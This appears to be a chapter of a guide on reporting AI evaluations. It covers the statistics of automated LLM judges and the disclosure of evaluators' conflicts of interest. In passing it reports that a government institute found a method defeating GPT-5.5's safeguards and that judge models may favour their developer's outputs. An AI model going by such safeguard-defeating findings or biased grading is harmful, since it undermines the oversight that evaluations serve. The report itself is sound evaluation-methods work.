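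A hidden test can also become less reliable without leaking, because a developer learns something from every score it gets back. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden test of 100 questions. All the versions have a true accuracy of 83%, and their errors are independent. The best of the 20 scores will be about 90% on average, by luck. If the company releases that version and reports its score, readers will see a gain of about seven points that isn't real. A report on a hidden test should therefore say how many versions the developer submitted and whether the published score was the best of them.

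## Reporting the errors of automated judges

Poor grading can produce a wrong score even when a benchmark is new, secret and free of faulty questions. Many tests now rely on an automated judge, whose mistakes directly affect the score. In the earlier example, five wrong grades out of 100 turned a true score of 80% into 83%. Evaluators can measure such errors by having people grade some of the same answers, and can then correct the score. The correction has its own uncertainty, which an ordinary confidence interval leaves out.

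### From rubric to verdict

The evaluator writes a rubric, which sets out what an answer needs for each grade. A prompt gives the judge the rubric, the question and the answer to grade, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The judge returns a verdict, such as a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. Software averages the verdicts.

Identifying an automated judge requires its prompt as well as the name of its underlying model. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) includes two judge prompts from a study of AI responses to workplace tasks. Under both, the judge acts as a worker in a particular occupation and rates how a manager would view a colleague's response, from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (superior quality, no edits needed). The first prompt presents a single response. The second presents all the responses to a task, usually five, after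 a worked example with real ratings. Switching one judge from the first prompt to the second moved its average rating from 1.2 points above the human workers' average to about 0.7 points below it.

A judge's random mistakes don't cancel out in a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a judge misgrades 5% of all answers at random and the tested model's true score is 80%. Because there are fewer wrong answers than right ones, the judge wrongly accepts only 1% of all answers but wrongly rejects 4%, so the measured score falls to 77%.

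Other errors are systematic. A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first, the longer one, or the one from its own developer's model. A judge may also be too lenient or too severe with every model. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 research papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark that includes an integrity check. They gave the benchmark's prompt and rubric to a second judge, a model from a different company. It passed twice as many papers as the official judge but ranked the agents' developers in the same order.

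### Agreement, consistency and validity

Evaluators usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure can be high for a useless judge. If 95 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, it agrees with people 95% of the time without having spotted a single wrong answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

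Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its actual agreement with people, so its kappa is zero. The judge that reported an 80% pass rate as 83% also agrees with people on 95 of 100 answers, but its chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17 ≈ 0.70, so its kappa is about 0.83.

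Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies on three public sets of labelled comparisons. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with an objectively correct choice, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa, with both on a 100-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

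Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance probably explains only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (the first answer, the second, or a tie). If these are about equally common, chance agreement is a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest of the gap. The researchers excluded comparisons that people had called a tie from raw agreement, but apparently included them in kappa. Anyone reporting either figure should say how they treated ties.

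Consistency, a different property, is how often the judge repeats its verdict when it is given the same item again. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 (1 would mean identical verdicts every time). Yet it picked the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The researchers had shown every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time.

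Judges that did well on one benchmark often did not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 13% of MT-Bench comparisons and 38% of JudgeBench comparisons. Answer length had almost no effect on any judge, though the researchers tried only one rubric. They also tested only English text and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

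The paper recommends five checks before anyone uses a judge:

- report kappa next to raw agreement
- show each pair in both orders
- repeat the test at least three times
- use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness
- before calling a highly consistent judge reliable, confirm that it picks neither position more than 60% of the time.

An evaluator can do all five on public data, but also needs human labels from the test in question, because the judges' rankings changed so much from one public benchmark to the next.

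Validity, meaning whether the verdicts measure what the evaluator says they measure, depends on how the report will use them. Suppose a worker rates five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means acceptable, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the responses in the same order as the worker but finds none acceptable, while the worker finds three. Lyu and Thompson use this example to introduce their comparison of 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of 4,501 responses. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

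A judge's ranking ability was a poor predictor of these errors. Claude Opus 4.7, which accepted 3.0% of responses, and a specially trained judge that accepted about 90% both picked the better of two responses in roughly 60% of pairs. An accurate average rating did not prevent the errors either. GPT-OSS-120B's mean rating was within 0.12 points of the workers', but its ratings clustered near the cut-off, and it accepted 78.4% of responses.

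Each response had only one worker's rating, so a disagreement with the judge could be the worker's mistake as easily as the judge's. Before attributing disagreements to the judge, an evaluator needs to measure how well people agree with each other by having at least two people grade some of the same responses.

### The judge clauses of the standards

NAAIMES gives the fullest advice. It says evaluators should treat automated grading as a design choice, because it can push them towards testing abilities that are easy to grade. They should compare the judge's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, check the judge for bias, use the same judge for every model they compare, and keep logs of its verdicts. AI scanners that search transcripts for cheating are also judges and need the same validation. NAAIMES also suggests several judges or rubrics, agreement statistics, and a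 correction called prediction-powered inference, but these are optional.

The guide does not specify how large the representative sample should be. If people check 50 verdicts and disagree with none, the judge's error rate could still be nearly 6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). A sample that contains only one model's answers, or mostly easy ones, is weak evidence of the judge's error rate on the rest of the test.

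Using several judges reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias they share. In the workplace study, groups of three judges still rated responses about 1.3 to 1.5 points lower on average than the workers did. More elaborate grading may not help. RAND researchers compared five ways of building a judge and found that a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points on their measure. Breaking the criteria into parts and having software optimise the prompt both did worse. In several cases the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

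NAAIMES also advises evaluators to consider using fixed rules instead of a judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a rule-based program to trace numbers in AI-written papers back to the experiments that produced them. People agreed with 78 (92%) of the program's 85 certifications, but it could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers they checked. An AI judge with the same evidence confirmed more of the genuine numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

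ISED asks evaluators to report precisely how they calculated the measure, whether with an automatic method, an AI judge or human graders. For an AI judge, that would include its version, its prompt and details of the human spot-checks. In a report that follows STREAM, this information belongs under the test's construction and grading.

Neither NAAIMES nor ISED requires the reported interval to include the judge's error. ISED's interval is meant to cover results on a different set of similar questions, and the NAAIMES sentence on uncertainty doesn't mention judges. NAAIMES comes closer because evaluators could choose to use prediction-powered inference, which would widen the interval to include the judge's error. Arawjo notes that the Canadian and NIST proposals also ask for "error mitigation" with AI judges, but again say little about how to do it. NIST invited comments on important practices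 missing from its AI 800-2 draft, so a later version could be more specific.

### Correcting a rate for misses and false alarms

A pass-or-fail judge makes two kinds of error, and a report should give a rate for each. In a test for harmful outputs, sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The flagged share then has two parts:

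observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to allow for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 outputs as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate is

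(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

About 20 of the 30 flags are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%. Nearly all the outputs are harmless, so 2% of them is more than the number of harmful outputs that the judge catches.

The evaluator also has to estimate the specificity. If the judge flags four of 200 outputs that people labelled harmless, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.8% to 5%. At 0.8%, the corrected rate would be 2.5%. At 3% or more, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the corrected rate would be zero or negative. The test therefore can't distinguish the model from one that never produces a harmful output. To bring the upper end of the false-alarm interval below 3%, the evaluator would need more than 1,100 harmless outputs with the same share of false alarms, and even more to allow for chance error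 in the number of flags.

When flags are this rare, it takes less work to have people read all 30 flagged outputs. If they confirm ten, at least 1% of the outputs were harmful, and the evaluator no longer needs to know the judge's specificity. The evaluator still needs to estimate how many harmful outputs the judge missed. A random sample of 200 outputs would give a poor estimate because it would contain only about two harmful ones. The evaluator can instead collect outputs from prompts that are likely to produce harmful ones, so long as the choice doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. If the sample included only outputs that the judge had flagged, its sensitivity would look perfect.

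The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. Its denominator is Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with an interval and treating every estimate with more caution when J is low.

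An automated judge's reported error rates can also be misleading if they come from the wrong sample. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether a special prompt made four AI models less likely to give overconfident medical answers. The main judge flagged 49.3% of 1,200 answers to an ordinary prompt and 24.7% of the answers to the special one. Three clinicians then reviewed samples of the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. Measured against their reviews, the judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55.

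A judge with that specificity should flag about 45% of answers even if all are safe. The judge flagged only 24.7% of answers to the special prompt, for which the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible true rate of −37%. The clinicians' figure therefore can't apply to those answers, which differ from the review sample in their mix of cases and prompts. With a second judge, from another company, the measured improvement was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Afrasyab recommends reporting the direction and relative size of such effects and not presenting the rates as absolute. That is good advice for any evaluator who has not measured the judge's errors on the same kind of answer.

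### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. It uses a small set of human labels to estimate how far the judge's average is from the human one, and the judge's many verdicts to make the estimate more precise. The steps are:

1. The judge grades every answer.
2. People grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
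3. On that sample, the evaluator subtracts the judge's pass rate from the human one. The result is the correction.
4. The evaluator adds the correction to the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers.
5. The standard error combines the chance error in the correction with the chance error in the judge's pass rate.

Suppose a test has 1,100 answers and people grade 100 of them. They pass 80 and the judge passes 85, so the correction is −5 points. The judge passes 83% of the other 1,000, which gives an estimate of 78%. To get the standard error, the evaluator counts the disagreements. If the judge passed eight answers that people failed and failed three that people passed, the standard error is

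√((0.11 − 0.05²)/100 + 0.83 × 0.17/1000) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

Here 0.11 is the share of labelled answers on which people and the judge disagreed, and 0.05 is the size of the correction. The corrected score's 95% interval is 71% to 85%. The judge's raw score would have had an interval of 81% to 85%, which is narrow only because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. The 100 human labels alone would have given 72% to 88%.

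A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight that depends on how closely they follow the human grades. The estimate is the human pass rate on the labelled answers, plus the weight times the difference between the judge's pass rates (unlabelled minus labelled answers). In the example, the best weight is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 78.7% with an interval of 72% to 85%. Without the judge, an interval that narrow would require about 155 human grades. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human grades, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human pass rate.

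PPI needs enough human labels, and it assumes that they are correct and come from a random sample of the answers under test. Arawjo's software gives no PPI result with fewer than 15 human labels, and that is a bare minimum. Arawjo's rule of thumb for a judge's quality uses the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's grades. By this rule, a judge is worth using at 0.4 or more and too poor to use below 0.2. The judge in the example, which agrees with people on 89 of 100 answers, falls just short of 0.4.

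Even a good judge only modestly reduces the number of human labels needed. Lyu and Thompson cite a 2025 proof that a judge no more accurate than the tested model can't reduce that number by more than half. This limit matters most for frontier models, since a more accurate judge may not exist. In their study, the judges' ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, which limits the reduction in standard error to about 4%. They found no consistent gain over using the human labels alone.

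A report can state a corrected result briefly: "The judge passed 83% of 1,000 answers. After correction with 100 randomly chosen human labels, the estimate is 78% (95% interval: 71% to 85%)." The report should include the raw figure so that readers can see how much the correction changed the result.

### Comparing models with the same judge

When a judge grades both models in a comparison, its errors cancel out if it makes the same errors on both, but a small difference in treatment can look like a difference in ability. Suppose two models each have a true score of 80% and a judge gives one of them an extra two points. With 10,000 separate questions for each model, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the lead appears to be real.

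Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many agreement statistics on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a slight bias becomes statistically detectable when a judge has little random error. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant result that was entirely false.

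Evaluators can widen a false gap between two models by measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct both scores. Suppose two models each have a true score of 70%, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either. It accepts 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more persuasively. The raw scores are 69% and 75%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 70% and 78.6%, which widens the false lead from 6 points to 8.6. The correction divides the gap by J, the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which is 0.7 for the first model. If J were 0.3, the same 6-point gap would become 20 points.

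Fiedler found such differences in real data by having two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known right answers. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. For one combination of subject and judge, a shared correction confidently put the wrong model ahead. PPI avoids this error because it uses labels for each model's own answers, but it needs twice as many labels. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model and sharing a correction only if the difference in J is small compared with its uncertainty.

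### A judge from the tested model's developer

Developers often have their own models available to grade their own models' answers. The commercial interest belongs in the conflict-of-interest disclosure, but the practice also raises technical concerns. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models recognised and preferred their own outputs. The judge and the tested model may also have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, in which case the judge would accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

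The recent studies do not show how large this effect is. Norman and colleagues didn't measure it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a judge from another company, but consider 30 papers too few to isolate the company's effect. In Fiedler's biology results, the Gemma judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, probably because Gemma 3's answers were harder to grade. Mistral Large, the other judge, showed the same pattern, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

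An evaluator can check for favouritism by comparing a model's lead under different judges. Suppose the developer's judge gives the developer's model 85% and a rival 80%, while a judge from another company gives them 78% and 76%. The drop in the lead from five points to two might be a sign of favouritism. The lower scores for both models are not, since they reflect the second judge's greater severity. A neutral second judge can be hard to find. Afrasyab's two judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also made two of the four tested models.

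Human labels give a more direct answer, but a small sample proves little. If people identify 100 wrong answers from each model, and the judge accepts 12 from its own developer's model and five from the rival, the difference is seven percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 14.7. With 300 wrong answers from each model and the same rates, the interval would be 2.6 to 11.4 points, which would be good evidence of unequal treatment. In any case, a report should name the judge's developer and give the judge's error rates for each tested model separately.

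### A proposed standard for judge scores

Lyu and Thompson propose a standard for reports that turn judge scores into averages or pass rates. It has six requirements:

1. **The target.** Before choosing a judge, state what the result will describe, such as single responses, an occupation or a whole AI system.
2. **Ranking.** Report how often the judge orders pairs as people do, with ties counted, and in what share of pairs it expresses a preference. If it sees several answers together, vary their order.
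3. **Level.** Report the judge's average bias with its uncertainty, the spread of its scores compared with people's, the full distribution, and the pass rate at several cut-offs.
4. **Simple controls.** Compare the judge with crude methods, such as a program that predicts ratings from word counts.
5. **Matching uncertainty.** Calculate intervals at the level of the claim, allow for related items, and report how reliable the human ratings are.
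6. **Fresh data.** After trying several judges or prompts, confirm the chosen one on data that played no part in the choice.

Their results show why the fourth requirement is useful. The best judge picked the better response in 65.8% of pairs, but a word-based program that had never seen the workers' occupations did so in 64.3%. Without that comparison, a reader might credit the judge with much more understanding of the work than the result supports.

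The first and third requirements affect which judge an evaluator should choose. In an experiment with the 32 judge set-ups that had rated nearly all the responses, choosing the judge that ranked pairs best led to an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the pass rate. Choosing the judge with the most accurate pass rate reduced the error to 5.8 points, with almost no loss in ranking accuracy. The researchers had already inspected these judges on the same data, so the gain might be smaller on a new test.

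The standard comes from one study of English-language office tasks, and parts of it, such as the spread of scores, don't apply to pass-or-fail verdicts. For those, evaluators can instead report sensitivity and specificity with the counts behind them. The standard also doesn't require the judge's version, prompt or developer, so an evaluator who follows it still has to add them.

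## Disclosing the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest

When a developer uses one of its own models to grade its others, readers know where to look for favouritism. Ties between people and organisations are harder to check. Usually nobody can show afterwards whether a tie changed a result, and readers can allow for a tie only if they know about it.

"Independent" can mean three things. An evaluator is independent in person if neither the organisation nor its staff stand to gain or lose from the result. It is independent in method if it chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results itself. It is independent in publication if it can publish its findings without the developer's permission. Evaluators often have one kind of independence without the others. For example, a university group might take no money from a developer but still need the developer's written approval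 to publish.

### Ties and how they bias a report

| Tie | Independence at risk | How it can bias a report |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | Person | The evaluator softens a finding to please its client |
| Shares in the developer | Person | A bad result lowers the value of the evaluator's own property |
| Hope of repeat work | Person | The evaluator avoids findings that might cost it the next contract |
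| Free model access or credits | Person | The evaluator fears losing access it can't get elsewhere |
| Staff movement and friendships | Person | Testers go easy on former colleagues or a possible employer |
| Test materials from the developer | Method | The evaluator looks only where the developer expected problems |
| Review before publication | Publication | The developer asks for milder wording or delays the report |
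| Non-disclosure terms | Publication | The evaluator leaves out facts that readers need |
| Developer's choice of results | Publication | Only the favourable results reach the system card |

Many evaluators and developers promise that payment will not depend on the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes this promise, and explains that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both. Some decline it. The promise deals with the crudest incentive but not with the hope of repeat work. Suppose an evaluator does four assessments a year for one developer at $200,000 each. If an unfavourable report lowers the chance that the developer renews the arrangement from 90% to 60%, the expected loss over the next year is

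0.30 × $800,000 = $240,000,

which is more than the fee for the report. No clause in the contract has to mention the result for this to matter.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer without being paid by it, as METR does for free computing access and unreleased models. According to NPR, METR otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and keeps control of its research methods. METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

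Ties of this kind are hard to avoid in a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Banning all former employees might therefore leave nobody competent to do the test. Disclosure is more practical, and it needn't name anyone. Staufer and colleagues suggest combining and anonymising the testers' backgrounds, so evaluators could report that two of their six testers used to work for the developer.

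Independence of method gets less attention, although developers often help with tests. OpenAI explains in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This help can improve a test, because an outsider who uses a poor harness may underestimate a dangerous ability. Tests done with a developer's help can also still produce damaging findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious queries from OpenAI. Its testers built their own attack harness and found a single method that defeated the safeguards across those queries. But the developer's queries also shape what a test covers, so a report should identify them.

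A developer's published score can influence an outside test too. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large discrepancies. This helps catch a faulty copy of the model, but evaluators may then look for errors only when the scores disagree. Suppose a developer reports 80% for a model whose true score is 70%. An outside evaluator with a grading bug that adds ten points will also get 80%, and may stop checking.

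Preregistration offers some protection. NAAIMES describes it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator sets up the model for testing. If the evaluator later publishes the dated plan, readers can see which tests it added or dropped after the first results came in.

### Permission to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, which show how much control a developer can have over publication. Under one excerpt, an assessor may publish research based on the work only if the use is non-commercial, the research discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes anything the assessor produced using a model, or a version of a model, that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date.

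Under those terms, if an assessor found that an unreleased model was dangerous and OpenAI then canceled the release, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public what it found. It could also need permission if it tested an early version and customers received a different one.

Another excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor may need approval to warn readers about the approval clause. OpenAI has made this easier by publishing the clause, but it calls the excerpts illustrative, so readers can't tell which terms applied to a particular report. A third excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then.

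OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and mentions reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which was not true of the other reports on METR's website. Without that disclosure, readers would have had no reason to treat the GPT-5 report differently from METR's other work.

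SecureBio gives developers a narrower role. It follows AEF-1, the voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group it belongs to. Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary.

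SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release, but it doesn't explain in its published practices how they fit with a contract that requires OpenAI's written approval. It may have negotiated different terms. An evaluator can settle this with one sentence in its report stating what the developer had the right to change or block.

A developer that controls which evaluations are published can distort the public record even if every report is honest. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of attempts, and a developer hires five evaluators who make 50 attempts each. Their results will differ by chance. If the developer includes only the most favourable result in its system card, the published rate will average about 5%. Each evaluator can disclose whether all of its results appeared, but only the developer knows how many evaluators it hired. A system card should therefore state how many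 outside evaluations the developer commissioned and how many it reported.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for its development. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with no more than about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time.

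In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

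OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them, and Epoch planned to withhold some solutions as a check. So OpenAI had paid for the test, had most of the answers and had itself run the evaluation behind the record score it announced. Readers in December knew only that OpenAI had run the evaluation, unless they noticed the new acknowledgement, which did not explain the access.

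No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that the first result was false. But if Epoch had disclosed the funding and the access in November, readers could have asked for a test on hidden problems as soon as OpenAI announced the result, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part.

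The case also shows that both the benchmark and the evaluation need a conflict-of-interest statement. An evaluator with no ties to a developer could run a benchmark that the developer had paid for and partly owned, and a statement covering only the evaluator's own ties would be true but incomplete.

### What the voluntary standards ask

Among the reporting proposals, Audit Cards are the most specific about money. Staufer and colleagues want a report to explain how the auditors were chosen, who funded them and what incentives the payment created. The card also covers the auditors' expertise and background. When the researchers scored existing reports, they gave full marks even if a safeguard, such as an outside review, was missing, as long as the report openly said so and justified it.

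ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer, so that readers can judge the potential bias and decide whether they need further independent tests. Deployers can also have a conflict of interest. A hospital group that has already bought an AI system, for example, has a reason to hope its own evaluation finds the system safe, even if it has no tie to the developer. ISED doesn't specify how much detail to give, and "we have a commercial relationship with the developer" could describe a $500 credit or most of an evaluator's income.

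The other documents cover fewer of these disclosures. OpenAI's playbook lists what outside reports on frontier systems should contain: the claim, the content of the tests, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. It omits payment, personal ties and the developer's review rights, although OpenAI had described its own payment and review terms six months earlier. An evaluator could therefore follow the whole list without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the test.

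The Frontier Model Forum (2025) values independent methods in outside assessments. Such a method may reveal a fault that the developer's own test missed, even if the developer pays for both. This benefit is separate from whether the outside team can take the financial risk of publishing the fault.

The NAAIMES guide has no clause on disclosing funding or ties, although it is written for third-party evaluators and discusses work for private firms. NIST's AI 800-2 draft has no separate section on the evaluator's independence. Evaluators who follow either document should add a disclosure statement based on Audit Cards or AEF-1.

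AEF-1 differs from these documents because it also governs the evaluator's conduct. As SecureBio applies it, the standard requires the evaluator to disclose any funding or the lack of it, refuse money that depends on the result, keep control of the methods and analysis, and disclose when it had too little access to assess a model properly. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no funding for other assessments. Evaluators, including SecureBio, wrote the standard, so it reflects their complaints about developers. Readers might also want rules for problems that evaluators have less reason to raise, such as relying on a single client for income.

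Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice must normally involve qualified independent external evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. The qualifications cover expertise, evaluation skills and information security. Signatories explain their choice of evaluators, or justify having none, in the Model Report. They should attach outside reports in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

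### Legal definitions of independence

Laws on audits tend to be more precise because someone may have to enforce them. The rules for New York City's hiring law define an independent auditor, and Illinois's Act on frontier models has provisions on audits. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and sets conditions for the auditor.

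| Rule | Ties it bars | Ties the auditor must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Any role in using, developing or distributing the tool; during the audit, a job with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either | No separate statement |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit; more than 10 consecutive years as auditor; fees that depend on the result | A declaration of interests |
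| Illinois SB 315 | Financial interests between auditor and developer; payment that depends on the result | Conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit, and how the auditor managed them |

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. NPR reported that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Neither firm mentioned the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

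None of the three laws currently applies to this work, but Accenture would probably fail New York City's test, since a firm that promotes a product to other companies arguably helps to distribute it. The result under the DSA's test would depend on whether sales work counts as a service "related to" the matters under audit. Accenture could argue that selling AI tools is unrelated to assessing their safety. The result in Illinois would depend on whether a sales partnership is a financial interest. There is a strong case that it is if the evaluator's income grows when more companies adopt the product.

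These laws address personal ties less directly. METR discloses close relationships with AI company staff, but the laws' prohibitions don't clearly cover such relationships. New York City's definition does also require an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and the Illinois report must cover the conflicts of the people involved. All three laws allow the audited company to pay the auditor. They limit the form of the payment, but the auditor still depends financially on the company.

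### Embedded evaluators and levels of assurance

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access similar to an employee's. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An embedded evaluator could instead follow a model through training and see tests that the developer never published. Sam Altman expressed interest in a similar arrangement in September, and OpenAI has since named four organisations for its own embedded assessments.

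But this access brings evaluators closer to the people they assess. Evaluators may share offices with the developer's staff for months, depend on them for help and start to see problems as the staff do. The developer can also end the arrangement. A report by embedded evaluators should therefore state who can remove them, what they may publish after they leave, and whether anyone denied them access they asked for.

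Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole organisation.

The paper recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-2 requires less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at risks across the company and access to more confidential information. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. AAL-3 extends these requirements, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

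Suppose a company claims that it never trained a model on a certain benchmark. At AAL-1, an auditor might have to accept the company's account and check it against the model's behaviour. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read training records and interview staff. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to detect forged records and coached witnesses.

These levels describe how much the auditor has to trust the company. The paper treats how much readers can trust the auditor as a separate question. An embedded team with a sales partnership could reach a high level of access and still have a strong reason to write a favorable report. A report that claims a level should put its independence statement next to that claim.

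To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to approach several auditors and hire the most compliant one. They also propose a non-profit body to supervise auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that test models, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and these organisations might gain from greater demand for audits. The paper lists the affiliations on its first page.

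### Disclosure, separate funding and confidentiality

Critics argue that disclosure changes little as long as developers pay evaluators and control their access. Readers can't correct a score for an evaluator's friendly relationship with the developer, and they often can't find a less conflicted source because most published scores come from only one party. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

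Under one proposal, frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. In Tech Policy Press, the proposal's supporters argue that philanthropic funding is too unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

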